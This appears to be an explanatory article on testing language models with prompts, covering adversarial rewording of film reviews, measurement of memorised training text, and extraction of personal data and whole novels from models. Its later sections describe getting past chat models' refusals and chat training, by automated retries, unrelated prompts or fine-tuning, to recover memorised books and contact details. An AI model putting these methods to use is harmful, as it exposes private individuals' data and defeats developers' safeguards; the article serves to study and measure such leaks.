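# Using prompts to test language models for privacy leaks and other safety defects

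## What a prompt probe is, and the 2022 experiment that raised the question

Prompt probing is a way of testing a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A tester chooses an input, called a prompt probe, so that the model's output shows whether the model has a particular defect. For example, the model might reproduce a stranger's phone number from its training text, or behave very differently whenever a certain rare phrase appears. Anyone who can type into a model can run such a test, often without help from the company that built it. Interpreting the result is harder, because a language model produces invented phone numbers as fluently as real ones.

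In *A Prompting-based Approach for Adversarial Example Generation and Robustness Enhancement*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022) prompted a language model to make small wording changes to film reviews that flipped another program's classification of them as favourable or unfavourable. In their conclusion, they suggested that researchers could use the same method to investigate other safety and security problems, including privacy. They gave the suggestion one sentence and did not test it, but much of the later work on testing models for leaks in effect does.

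### How language models store and produce text

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word on average. Most current models work by next-token prediction: given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could follow. The probability of a three-token text is then

p(w1, w2, w3) = p(w1) × p(w2 | w1) × p(w3 | w1, w2)

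where the upright bar means "given". Longer texts follow the same pattern. To write, software picks one token by these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. BERT, a model that Google published in 2018, learned by mask filling instead. Its training hid words at random positions, and BERT had to predict each hidden word from the text on both sides of the gap.

A model with only this training is a base model. It continues whatever text it receives, so if given the opening of a letter, it writes more of the letter. Developers make a chat model by training a base model further, on example conversations and on people's ratings of its answers, until it answers questions and declines some requests. This complicates testing, because a chat model that prints nothing about a person may lack the information or may have learned to decline.

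The information in a language model's output comes from its weights and its context. The weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next. The larger version of BERT has 340 million of them, and current chat models have far more. The context is the text the model receives at run time, including the user's question, the operator's instructions, and any documents that software has fetched, so it changes with each conversation.

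Testers also differ in what they can see. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) defines the black-box case as one in which the attacker doesn't know the model's design, weights or training data, and can only send inputs and look at the predictions and confidence scores that come back. Chat services usually show their customers only the text. Testers with white-box access can also see the model's weights and internal activity.

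### Three sources of a private fact

Suppose a model writes that a certain person lives in Leeds. The model may have memorised this statement from its training text, meaning that its weights store the statement well enough for the model to reproduce it. The statement may instead have been in the context, perhaps in an email that an assistant program had just fetched. Or nobody may ever have written it down, and the model inferred it from something else the person wrote, such as a complaint about a local bus route. Deleting the statement from the training data would help only if the model had memorised it.

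Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, make the same distinctions when they classify privacy incidents. The model can act as a data store, as an agent that passes on information in its context, or as an inference engine. They also include incidents in which the model searches the public web for scattered details, and those in which a provider leaks chat transcripts and the model plays no direct part. Of the 1,322 research papers they surveyed from 2016 to 2025, 92% were about either memorised training data or cryptographic protection of chats. The rest covered leaks from context, inference, or web searches by the model.

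A model can leak its context without quoting it. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), which reports black-box tests of eight proprietary models, concludes that a secret affects the probabilities of a model's outputs for as long as it remains in the context. The experiments covered only digits and yes-or-no attributes. Still, a tester who searches the output for the secret itself could miss this kind of leak.

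To tell the sources apart, a tester changes one and holds the others constant. *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions* (2020) describes a simple version for general knowledge, in which the tester asks the model a question on its own, asks it again with a relevant passage attached, and compares the answers. An answer that appears only with the passage came from the passage or from an inference that the passage made possible. Inference is hard to rule out because the model can draw on any hint the tester wrote into the prompt.

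### Fill-in-the-blank tests of knowledge

Researchers used prompts to measure language models before anyone tried them on film reviews. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) rewrote known facts as sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___", and counted a fact as known if the model ranked the right word first. The larger BERT model knew 32.3% of facts by this measure, averaged over 41 kinds of relation from the database Wikidata, and 1.4% of dates of birth in a separate collection. They argued that such scores are a lower bound, because another wording might have drawn out an answer that theirs missed. Similarly, *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) argues that the fill-in-the-blank format can understate what newer models, which predict the next token, recall.

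This experiment uses Wikidata as the ground truth, the independent record the tester checks each output against. A match is weak evidence that the model has stored the fact. Always giving the most common answer for each relation would have scored up to 22.0% on the same Wikidata facts, and Petroni and colleagues warned that BERT might be relying on words that often occur together. Treating every right answer as proof of a stored fact would therefore produce false positives, which are positive results when the thing tested for is absent.

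Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* showed how to catch some of them. Other groups had by then replaced handwritten prompts with prompts that a computer tunes on example facts, and Zhong and colleagues went further by tuning the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model. Accuracy with the smaller BERT rose from 31.1% with handwritten prompts to 48.6%. BERT did not necessarily know the extra facts already, because the tuned prompts had picked up regularities from the examples. When Zhong and colleagues ran the tuning on a copy of the network with random weights, which had learned nothing from any text, the prompts still produced a fair number of correct answers. A simple word-counting program with no language model reached 24.6% on the test, and 59.6% on questions about membership of organisations, partly because anything with "football" in its name tends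 to belong to FIFA.

The run with random weights is a negative control, meaning the same test applied where the defect cannot be present, so every hit is a false positive. The word "football" is a cue, a part of the prompt that makes it possible to guess the answer without having memorised it. Personal names are also cues. Zhong and colleagues cite earlier work in which BERT tended to place people with stereotypically Italian names in Rome, which is correct for many Italians.

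### How the film-review experiment worked

The experiment of 2022 looked for adversarial examples. These are inputs that someone has altered slightly so that a program gets them wrong although a person would still get them right. Research on them began with images, where an alteration can be too small to see. In a text every alteration is visible, so the definition has to lean on meaning. Jin and colleagues put it in two conditions. If F is the classifier, X the original text and X′ the altered one, then

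F(X′) ≠ F(X) and Sim(X, X′) ≥ ε

The classifier must change its answer, and some measure of similarity between the original text and the new one must stay above a threshold ε. People must also give both texts the same label, and the new text must read naturally.

Their own method, TextFooler, searches for word substitutions that change a classifier's answer. It deletes each word of a text in turn to find which ones most affect the classifier's confidence, then tries up to 50 near-synonyms for each important word, checking part of speech and sentence similarity, until the answer changes. Against a BERT classifier, this took an average of 166 queries for a short review and 1,134 for a long one.

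Yang and colleagues wanted a language model to propose the changes, so that the attacker would not have to query the classifier after every word. They called the method PAT. One of their published examples starts from the line "You watch for that sense of openness, the little surprises", which the classifier correctly labels positive.

1. The program blanks out about 15% of the words at random. In this case the gaps included the "the" before "little surprises".
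2. In front of the gapped line it puts a sentence with the opposite verdict: "It is a bad movie."
3. BERT fills the gaps. It reads the hostile sentence along with the rest, and this is supposed to pull its choices towards words with a negative flavour. Here it wrote "of" for "the".
4. The program uses WordNet, a lexical database of English, to keep out any filler that is an antonym of the original word.
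5. It removes the added sentence, which leaves "You watch for that sense of openness, of little surprises."
6. The classifier labels the new line. It now answers negative.

Each review went through this process 50 times, with a different set of gaps each time. TextFooler failed on the line about openness because it searches among synonyms, and "the" has few.

Step 2 has a precedent in knowledge probing. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models: Birds Can Talk, But Cannot Fly*, put a misleading word before a question that BERT had answered correctly, as in "Talk? Birds can ___". BERT then filled the blank with "talk".

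### What the 200 texts showed

Yang and colleagues ran PAT and TextFooler on 200 randomly chosen texts from each of three collections: short film reviews, long reviews from IMDB, and pairs of sentences where the classifier must judge whether one follows from the other. They also tried a version of PAT in which BERT was first trained on fewer than 500 adversarial examples made by TextFooler. In the table, the percentage is the share of attacks that changed a BERT classifier's answer. The number in brackets is perplexity, which measures how badly another language model, GPT-2, predicts the altered text. Lower values mean more fluent text.

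| Texts | TextFooler | PAT | PAT after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short reviews | 48.4% (600) | 43.0% (396) | 55.3% (590) |
| Long IMDB reviews | 82.6% (192) | 30.3% (94) | 53.5% (148) |
| Sentence pairs | 69.9% (1,023) | 66.3% (456) | 84.0% (602) |

The two methods perform about equally well on short reviews. The published percentages are consistent with 77 successes among 179 reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly beforehand, and with so few reviews, a 43% success rate has a margin of error of about seven points. The difference on long reviews is far too large to be due to chance. Yang and colleagues attribute it to the position of the added sentence, which has little influence on blanks a hundred words later.

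Plain PAT has a fluency advantage, but it nearly disappears after practice, at least on short reviews, where 590 is hardly better than 600. The practice examples came from TextFooler, and they seem to have made PAT's output clumsy in the same way. These figures also call for some caution, because the journal version, *A prompt-based approach to adversarial example generation and robustness enhancement* (2024), repeats the 66.3% for sentence pairs but gives a perplexity of 128 where the 2022 version has 456.

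Yang and colleagues also limited TextFooler to the five closest candidates for each word, to reduce invalid substitutions. They note that its success rate exceeds 90% with the original 50 candidates, so PAT is well behind an unrestricted search. But PAT adds variety, since about half (50.7%) of its 77 successes on short reviews were on reviews where the restricted TextFooler had failed. In the journal version, which compares two more rival methods, the corresponding share is 19.4%, presumably because it counts only reviews where all the rivals failed.

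The wording of the hostile sentence evidently matters. Using "I think it is boring" and its positive counterpart lowered the success rate from 43.0% to 34.6%, though they express much the same opinion as the original sentences. But the paper reports no negative control, such as a run with a neutral sentence or with none. BERT had 50 attempts at each review, and random rewording might flip a fair number of verdicts without a malicious prompt. It is therefore unclear how many of the 77 successes were due to the prompt.

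There is a similar reason to doubt that PAT exposes a flaw in BERT itself, which classifiers built on BERT then inherit. PAT did almost as well (42.0%) against an older type of network that was not built on BERT. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the examples transfer between models, but it could equally mean that sentiment classifiers in general are easy to fool. Another result supports their view that the examples reveal real weaknesses. When they retrained the BERT classifier to treat each review the same as PAT's gapped, prefixed version of it, the success rate of TextFooler, an entirely different method, fell from 48.4% to 30.6% on short reviews.

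### Whether the meaning survived

A success counts only if the altered review keeps its original meaning, and PAT relies on the antonym list to check this. The list blocks "bad" as a replacement for "good", but it doesn't block most other changes of meaning. In Yang and colleagues' diagram of their method, BERT replaces "Sunday" with "Friday", which is not an antonym. The sentence now gives a different day, although the reviewer's opinion of the film is the same. In another published example, the filler changes "a better way to describe it" to "a better way to like it", which makes it hard to tell what the reviewer thought. Some outputs are not English, as when a film that might have "been fleshed out" becomes one that might have "been thinking going".

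The 2022 version contains no human ratings of whether meaning was preserved, and the journal version's tables add automatic similarity scores of around 98%. Studies of other word-swapping attacks give reason to distrust such scores. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people whether the changes made by one such attack, TextFooler, preserved the meaning. The average answer was 3.28 on a scale of 5, where 4 means "agree". When they tightened the similarity thresholds to fit human judgment and added a grammar check, the attack's success rate dropped from over 80% to under 20%.

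Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust!*, come closest to PAT's case, because two of the four attacks they examined also take their replacement words from BERT's gap filling. People who saw the changes in context rated these two attacks 2.55 and 1.85 out of 7 for preserving meaning. The scores were low because BERT picks words that fit the gap, and "terrible" fits most gaps that "wonderful" fits. Across all four attacks, they estimated that 96% to 99% of the successes were invalid. They did not examine PAT, whose antonym list should remove some of the worst cases, but whose hostile sentence favors replacements that change the meaning.

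These estimates rest on a demanding standard. For a sentiment classifier, it may be enough that a reader would still call the review favourable. TextFooler did well by that test, since Jin and colleagues found that people gave original and altered short reviews the same label 92% of the time. The long review in the journal version of Yang's paper would surely pass too. The changes turn a full stop into a comma, replace "however" with "yes" and put "but" before "seriously", and the classifier's label changes from positive to negative. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) reports that people can write a substantial number of valid examples by hand. So the defect exists, and the 43.0% is best taken as an upper limit on how often PAT finds it.

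### From film reviews to privacy

Yang and colleagues made their suggestion about privacy in 2022, a year after other researchers had extracted memorised training text from GPT-2. Both kinds of test use prompts, but PAT prompts one model to look for the defect in another, the classifier, while a privacy test examines the model that receives the prompt. Robustness research has since moved towards testing the prompted model too. In *An LLM Can Fool Itself*, Xu, Kong and colleagues (2024) use prompts to audit a large language model's own robustness.

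Checking the answer is also much harder than judging whether a review is still favourable, which any reader can do. Looking at an email address doesn't reveal whether it is real, whose it is, or how the model got it.

When a prompt contains a person's name and the model responds with an email address, the address counts as a leak only if it appears in a ground truth such as the training data, which makes it a verified value. The tester must also rule out a guess. If the prompt mentions the employer, and the employer forms every address from first name and surname, the model can construct the address from that cue without any memory of the person. A negative control measures how often guessing alone succeeds, either by giving the same prompts to a model that never saw the data or by asking about people who do not occur in it. To attribute the address to the model's weights, the tester must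 also know that it was nowhere in the context.

The number of attempts also matters. If each guess has a 1% chance of being right, there is a 39% chance that at least one of fifty will be (1 − 0.99^50), so a single match after fifty tries means little unless the control also got fifty tries. A run with no match is hard to interpret because, as Petroni and colleagues noted in 2019, a differently worded prompt might have succeeded.

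## Memorised text in GPT-2 and other models with known training data

The most direct privacy test of a language model is extraction, getting the model to output memorised training text verbatim or nearly so. Testers need a ground truth to confirm an extraction, so researchers started with models whose training data somebody could search. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues chose GPT-2 for *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020). OpenAI had released the model but not its training data, 40 gigabytes of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The team therefore couldn't fit their method to the data, but OpenAI could check the text they extracted.

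On average, GPT-2 predicted new text almost as well as its training text, but an average can hide a small number of texts that the model predicts far better than the rest. At the time, the similar averages seemed to rule out learning by rote, and many people in the field thought that large models stored very little text word for word.

### Searching GPT-2 for copied text

Without looking for any particular text, Carlini and colleagues had the largest version of GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights, write 200,000 passages of 256 tokens in each of three ways. The first used a prompt containing only a marker for the start of a text. The second used the same prompt but chose the first 20 tokens much more randomly than usual, so that the passages would begin differently. The third used a prompt of 5 to 10 tokens taken from a separate collection of web pages.

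This produced 600,000 passages, too many to look up. To find the likely copies, the team used membership inference, which means judging whether a given text was in the training data. The simplest score is perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a passage well. An unusually low score may mean the model was trained on that passage. Perplexity alone worked badly because GPT-2 also gave high probability to passages that repeated "I love you" or counted from 1 to 100. The team therefore compared GPT-2's predictions with a second measure of predictability, such as the predictions of a smaller version of GPT-2 or how well the file-compression program zlib could compress the text. Repetitive text compresses to almost nothing, so a passage that GPT-2 predicts easily is a better candidate if it compresses badly.

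Three kinds of prompt and six scores gave 18 combinations. The team took 100 high-ranking passages from each, searched the web for all 1,800, and sent them to OpenAI to compare with the training data. They confirmed that 604, about a third, were memorised. Prompting with web snippets and ranking the output by the zlib comparison worked best, with 67 of 100 passages confirmed. Ranking by plain perplexity found 39 in 100 with the same snippets and 9 in 100 with the empty prompt.

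Most of the 604 memorised passages were material such as news reports, error logs, software licences and forum pages. But 46 contained the names of individuals who were not in the news, and 32 contained contact details, half for businesses and half for private individuals. One passage gave a person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number. Another contained the usernames of six people from an online chat that appeared in a single training document. All of this came from the public web, though some of the pages had since disappeared. Carlini and colleagues argue that reproducing it can still breach privacy, because someone who posts a phone number for the users of a software project has not agreed to its appearing in an unrelated conversation.

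The 604 cases are 0.1% of the passages generated, but the team examined only 1,800, so the true share is probably higher. However, OpenAI's search counted a passage as a match if short overlapping fragments of it occurred close together in the training data, which could have produced a few false positives. False statements can also contain copied fragments. GPT-2 wrote a news report about a real murder that named a victim of an unrelated nightclub shooting as the killer.

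The results depended heavily on the prompt. GPT-2 continued "3.14159" correctly for 25 digits, but it continued "pi is 3.14159" correctly for 799. The team had found 273 texts by prompting with web snippets. They could not reliably reproduce any of these by using the same snippet again, but they could reproduce nearly all of them by supplying everything that came before the memorised part.

### The known-opening test

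If the text before a passage is the best prompt for it, a tester who has the training data can use that text as the prompt. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) made this a standard measurement, the known-opening test. The tester takes a sequence from the training data, gives the model all but the last 50 tokens, and checks whether it produces those 50 tokens exactly. The model uses greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, so each opening has only one continuation.

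The test was applied mainly to GPT-Neo, a family of four models with between 125 million and 6 billion weights. They were trained on the Pile, a public collection of 825 gigabytes of books, web pages, code and other text. The extraction rate rose by about 19 percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size. The models rarely reproduced sequences that occurred only a few times in the Pile, and reproduced heavily repeated ones much more often. Extraction also rose with the length of the opening, and the largest model completed 33% of the test sequences after an opening of 50 tokens and 65% after one of 450.

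The last result makes models harder to audit. A model reproduces some memorised text only after a long, exact opening, which an outsider is unlikely to have. This protects the text from casual discovery, but a tester without the training data will also miss it.

These percentages are a poor estimate of how much of the Pile the models memorised overall, because the team chose sequences that over-represented repeated text. When they drew sequences at random and prompted the models with openings of about 950 tokens, the largest model completed 7% of the sequences and the smallest 4%.

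Larger models might complete more sequences because they are better at guessing, so the team ran a negative control. They gave the same openings to GPT-2, which was trained on a different collection of web text. It completed about 6% of the sequences chosen for repetition, against 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. The sequences GPT-2 completed were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. Larger versions of GPT-2 did not do noticeably better than smaller ones, so better guessing can't explain why larger GPT-Neo models completed more sequences.

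Larger models reproduce more of their training data than smaller ones in the same family, but this does not always hold between families. OPT, a family from another developer, learned from an overlapping collection with the duplicates removed. Its version with 66 billion weights reproduced a smaller share of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo. The reason may be the removal of duplicates or small differences between the collections, but Carlini and colleagues could not tell without OPT's exact training data. In a direct comparison, removing repeated strings cut extraction from 3.6% to 1.2% for sequences that had occurred fewer than 35 times, but did not help with those repeated more than about 100 times. T5, which learned by filling gaps as BERT did, restored the missing tokens in only 3.5% of sequences repeated 100 times, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 53.6%, though the two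 tasks are not quite the same.

### Why a match has to be long

A model can complete a short text correctly without having seen it. If it predicts each token of a formulaic text correctly 80% of the time, and each prediction is independent, it will get 10 tokens in a row right about 11% of the time, but 50 in a row only about once in 70,000 attempts.

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measured false positives in extraction tests on OLMo 2, a model whose training data is public. Given openings from Wikipedia articles in that data, the version with 32 billion weights completed the next 10 tokens exactly in 7.54% of cases. It did the same in about 1.84% of cases for comparable articles that were not in the data, so roughly 24% of the apparent extractions were false positives. Some researchers count even shorter matches, and a dispute over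 five-word matches in books is partly about such false positives.

Fifty tokens is the usual minimum. In ordinary English that is about 37 words, though in the Pile, which includes computer code, it averages 25. But even a match of this length can be a false positive, as GPT-2's number sequences showed, so Cooper and colleagues propose setting the bar by experiment. The tester collects N control texts of the same kind and length that the model has never seen, and works out how probable the model makes each true ending. For the text under suspicion, the tester then computes

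(1 + c) / (N + 1)

where c is the number of controls whose endings are at least as probable. If the tester has 999 controls and will accept a false positive rate of 1%, the text counts as memorised only when no more than nine controls score as high.

This rule also solves a problem that Carlini and colleagues met in 2020. A model will repeat almost any sentence if the prompt contains it and asks for it back, so almost every sentence would count as extractable. They avoided the problem by keeping prompts short. With controls, no special rule is needed, because a chat version of OLMo 2 repeated 3,000 training texts and 3,000 other texts at essentially the same rate, so the training texts do not stand out from the controls.

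The guarantee depends on how well the controls match the suspected texts. It also applies to one text at a time, so a tester who checks 10,000 unseen texts at the 1% level should expect about 100 false alarms. Like any prompt probe, the test can also miss text that the model has memorised.

### Why one answer is not enough

A single wrong token can stop greedy decoding from reproducing memorised text. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, give an example from Pythia, another family of models trained on the Pile. The model got the first 36 tokens of an ending right, but the correct next token ranked second in probability, so greedy decoding picked the wrong one and the rest of the output diverged from the original. Sampling instead draws each token at random according to its probability. When Hayes and colleagues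 sampled from the 40 most likely tokens at each step, the model had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole ending correctly.

Real users generally get sampled answers and can ask again. If a continuation has probability q per draw, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent draws is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If each draw has a chance q of producing the text, a tester needs at least log(1 − p) / log(1 − q) draws to have a chance p of seeing it. When q = 0.001, the tester needs 693 draws for a 50% chance and 2,995 for a 95% chance. After 20 draws, the chance of having seen the text is 2%.

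Anyone with access to token probabilities can calculate q, the product of the probabilities of the correct tokens, in one pass of the model over the text, without making all those draws. Chat services that show only the text don't allow this.

Hayes and colleagues tested models on 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron, whose archive is part of the Pile. A Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights completed 1.3% of them by greedy decoding. With enough draws, the figure rose to a maximum of 9.04%. For the 12-billion-weight model, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. Greedy decoding can also rank models incorrectly. A small Pythia model appeared to leak more than a GPT-Neo model of similar size under greedy decoding, but less whenever several draws were allowed.

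However, the greedy figure can also overstate how much a user would extract with only a few draws. A user needs more than 17 draws per email to have an even chance of extracting as much as the greedy test found in the 2.8-billion-weight model.

A model might produce a text that was not in its training data if it is sampled hundreds of thousands of times. Hayes and colleagues tested this with 10,000 emails from a spam collection outside the training data. Within 500,000 draws, 0.3% of these emails and 4.4% of the Enron emails had at least a 90% chance of being produced. The gap is large, but spam and office correspondence are different kinds of writing. The matched comparison that Cooper and colleagues later proposed would require a control set more similar to the Enron emails.

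Cooper and colleagues' results with books show that some memorised text is practically impossible to extract. For 50-token endings from books, the probability threshold they set for Llama 3.1 70B using unseen text lay between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. An ending with a probability just above the higher figure counts as memorised, yet a user would need around 7 × 10²⁰ draws for an even chance of seeing it. They therefore call a text extractable only if it passes the comparison with unseen text and would almost certainly appear within a realistic number of draws. This matters for privacy because a phone number that takes 50 attempts to extract is exposed, while one that takes 10²⁰ is safe from this kind of attack, even though the weights contain information about both.

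The same formula works for diffusion language models, which fill in a text in steps, not necessarily from left to right. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) calculates q by multiplying together the probabilities of recovering each correct token at the step where the model fills it in. A token is easier to predict when more of its neighbours are already filled in, so q can depend on the order in which the model fills in tokens as well as on the opening.

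### Counting near misses

A test that requires 50 identical tokens misses a copy that differs by one comma. Allowing small differences is simple when there is only one greedy output to check. Adding up the probabilities of every acceptable variant is much harder, because there are more than a trillion ways to change up to two tokens in a 50-token ending. Estimating the total probability by sampling can take about 100,000 draws for a single text.

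*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs less computation. The program builds endings one token at a time, extending the 20 most probable partial endings with each of their 40 most likely next tokens and keeping the best 20. At the last step it keeps all the complete endings, up to 800, and adds the probabilities of those within five token edits of the true one. The sum may be too low but not too high, because the program may have discarded other acceptable variants. The search takes about as much computation as 20 ordinary draws.

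The table gives the share of 10,000 Wikipedia sequences from OLMo 2 32B's training data that each version of the test counted as extracted. In the second row, a sequence counts if the model has at least a 0.001 chance of producing it per draw.

| Test | Exact match | Up to five token edits |
|---|---|---|
| One greedy answer | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability per draw | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The usual greedy exact test finds less than a quarter of the memorised text that the most inclusive version finds. Looser matching could also let in more false positives, but the same tests on 5,000 Wikipedia sequences written after the model's training data ended gave rates close to zero, even with five edits allowed.

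Near misses often differ only trivially from the original text. For *The Great Gatsby*, 1,606 sequences passed with Llama 2 70B only when near misses counted, and 1,289 of them had no chance of appearing verbatim under this way of sampling. In one case the only change was a space after a dash, and the altered version had a probability of 0.777. Hardly anyone would say that the space makes it a different text. But near misses are a poor guide to leaks of data such as phone numbers, where a single wrong digit matters.

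### What a trained prompt adds

All these tests use the natural opening of a text. Ozdayi, Peris and colleagues tested whether putting something in front of the opening could draw out more memorised text, in *Controlling the Extraction of Memorized Data from Large Language Models via Prompt-Tuning* (2023). Like Zhong and colleagues in their work on BERT, they tuned numbers that take the place of words inside the model, which requires white-box access. They tuned these numbers on 14,000 sequences from the Pile, without changing the model's weights, and tested them on 1,000 other sequences.

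The 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model completed 54.3% of the test sequences exactly when given a trained prompt 100 tokens long, 9.3 percentage points more than when given only the opening of each sequence. The smallest model gained 8.9 points. The larger model's rate without the trained prompt, about 45%, is high because the benchmark's designers chose sequences that are fairly easy to extract.

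Ozdayi and colleagues also trained a prompt to reduce extraction. Adding a single artificial token before the user's text cut extraction from the same model to about 1%, but raised the model's perplexity on other text by 16.9%. The weights did not change, so the memorised text was still in the model. Someone testing the model through a service that adds the token could miss this text, while anyone with the weights could leave the token out. The team did not test the defence against their own attack, because their design gives the attacker and the defender different kinds of access.

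The extra 9.3 points are harder to explain, but most of them probably come from memorised text. Like Zhong and colleagues' tuned prompts, this one might have picked up regularities from its examples, such as the layout of software licences. Ozdayi and colleagues do not report testing it on text outside the training data, or on a model not trained on the Pile, which would settle the question. Still, regularities help much less in producing 50 exact tokens than in guessing a one-word answer. Few of these endings are easy to guess, since the largest GPT-2 completed only 1.9% of them without a trained prompt.

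The danger is greater when someone tunes a prompt to produce one particular text. Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a text counts as memorised if a computer search can find a shorter prompt that makes the model output it. The method succeeds with a famous saying by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky. But Cooper and colleagues, using Llama 2 13B, found that it also succeeds with a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, years after the model was trained. The model can't have memorised that remark, so the search must have found a prompt that steered the model to it. Success with this method is therefore no evidence that a model has memorised Gretzky's saying, though it may well have.

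### Does membership inference help?

Testers who can't look up an output in the training data have to judge from the model's behaviour whether it was memorised, as Carlini and colleagues did when they picked their 1,800 candidates. Researchers have since proposed many more scores for this. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) tested whether these scores improve the known-opening test when the tester samples several endings and has to choose one.

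In one test, the 1.3-billion-weight GPT-Neo model wrote 20 endings for each of 1,000 openings from the benchmark that Ozdayi and colleagues used. Choosing the ending to which the model assigned the highest probability gave the right one for 50.8% of the openings. The best of ten other scores was right for 51.0%. Comparing the text with a lower-case version of itself, which had worked well on GPT-2, was right for only 43.7%. This may be because the scores in the GPT-2 search had to separate rare text from repetitive rubbish, whereas here all the candidates continue the same opening and are about equally complex.

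Even the best choice was wrong for nearly half the openings, so the tester also needs to know which answers to trust. Membership inference helped somewhat more with this. The model's own probability ranked a random right answer above a random wrong one 82.6% of the time. A score that compares how predictable the ending is with and without its opening raised this to 87.9%. But when the threshold was set to accept 5% of the wrong answers, that score accepted only 41% of the right ones, compared with 37% for the model's probability alone.

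Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, retrain the model during the test. They reward it for producing endings close to the true one, on the theory that text it has seen before will be easier to reproduce. As with trained prompts, but to a greater degree, this raises the concern that the training could teach the model the text it is meant to reveal. To limit this, they mix the true ending with endings from other texts and reward a match with any of them. They also treat seen and unseen texts the same way and base the test on the difference between the two.

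On scientific papers, the basic version of the method ranked a seen text above an unseen one 91.8% of the time, compared with 81.5% for sampling without retraining. But the unseen papers were all later than the seen ones, and Al Sahili and colleagues cite work by Meeus and colleagues in which a simple word-counting program could separate such sets without using a language model. Yin and colleagues also used a set of Wikipedia articles designed to reduce date differences. On that set, the method scored 59.1% and sampling scored 54.3%, while random guessing would score 50%.

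## Whole books from commercial chat models

Commercial chat models are harder to test for memorised text than GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. A chat model given the opening of a novel may discuss the passage or decline to continue it, and its developer usually keeps the training data secret. Researchers have still recovered most of the text of several novels by prompting such models.

### Text that chat training hides

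Chat training changes how a model responds to a text, but much of what the model memorised earlier stays in its weights. The known-opening test mostly fails on chat models because they have learned to answer a message instead of completing it. Companies also put filters between the model and the user. Google's Gemini, for example, sometimes returns an empty answer with a notice naming the book that the filter recognised. If a tester finds no match, a filter may have removed the text.

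In 2022, Perez and colleagues had one language model write test questions for another and counted the answers that leaked training text. A model can write far more questions than a human team, but counting the leaks requires a copy of the training data.

Nasr and colleagues had no copy of the training data when they tested ChatGPT in 2023, so they compared its output with a large collection of web text that OpenAI had probably used too. They counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens, and would have missed anything ChatGPT had memorised from outside the collection. They got past its chat training with prompts unrelated to the texts they recovered. Mireshghallah (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment Through the Lens of Non-verbatim Memorization*, reports that they recovered more than 10,000 training examples for $200 in queries. The longest was slightly over 4,000 characters, or a page or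 two of a book.

In a later study, published at the ICLR conference in 2025, Nasr and colleagues used OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service, which lets customers adapt a model to their own work by training it further on a fairly small set of examples. They turned ChatGPT back into a program that continues text and recovered memorised passages, including pieces of *New York Times* articles.

### Asking for the rest of the book

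These studies collected whatever memorised text the models happened to produce. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) instead tried to extract particular books. They tested four commercial models between mid-August and mid-September 2025: Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3.

The procedure has two phases. In the first, the tester splits the opening sentence or two of a book, gives the model the first part and asks it to continue. The model passes if an unbroken run of words in its answer matches at least 60% of the part held back. In the second, the tester keeps asking the model to continue until the model refuses, the model writes that the book has ended, or the tester reaches a fixed limit on requests. The tester supplies no text from the book beyond the opening.

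Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with plain instructions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the team first had to use an automated method to get past the refusals. For the first Harry Potter book, this took 258 attempts on Claude and 5,179 on GPT-4.1.

A copy of a whole novel is never perfect, so the team measured near-verbatim recall, which tolerates small differences without counting coincidental matches. A program computes it as follows.

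1. It finds the runs of words that appear in both the book and the output, in the same order.
2. It joins neighbouring runs if no more than two words separate them, then discards any block shorter than 20 words.
3. It joins the remaining blocks across gaps of up to ten words, then discards any block shorter than 100 words.
4. It adds up the matching words in the blocks that are left, m, and divides by the number of words in the book, |B|:

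near-verbatim recall = m / |B|

In one passage of *Frankenstein*, six exact runs separated by small changes became one block of 141 words. m excludes the words in the gaps and any text that the model produced out of order, so the measure is more likely to miss copying than to exaggerate it.

The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The cost covers the second phase only.

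| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest block | Requests to continue | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | 480 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | 171 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | 52 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | 31 | $1.37 |

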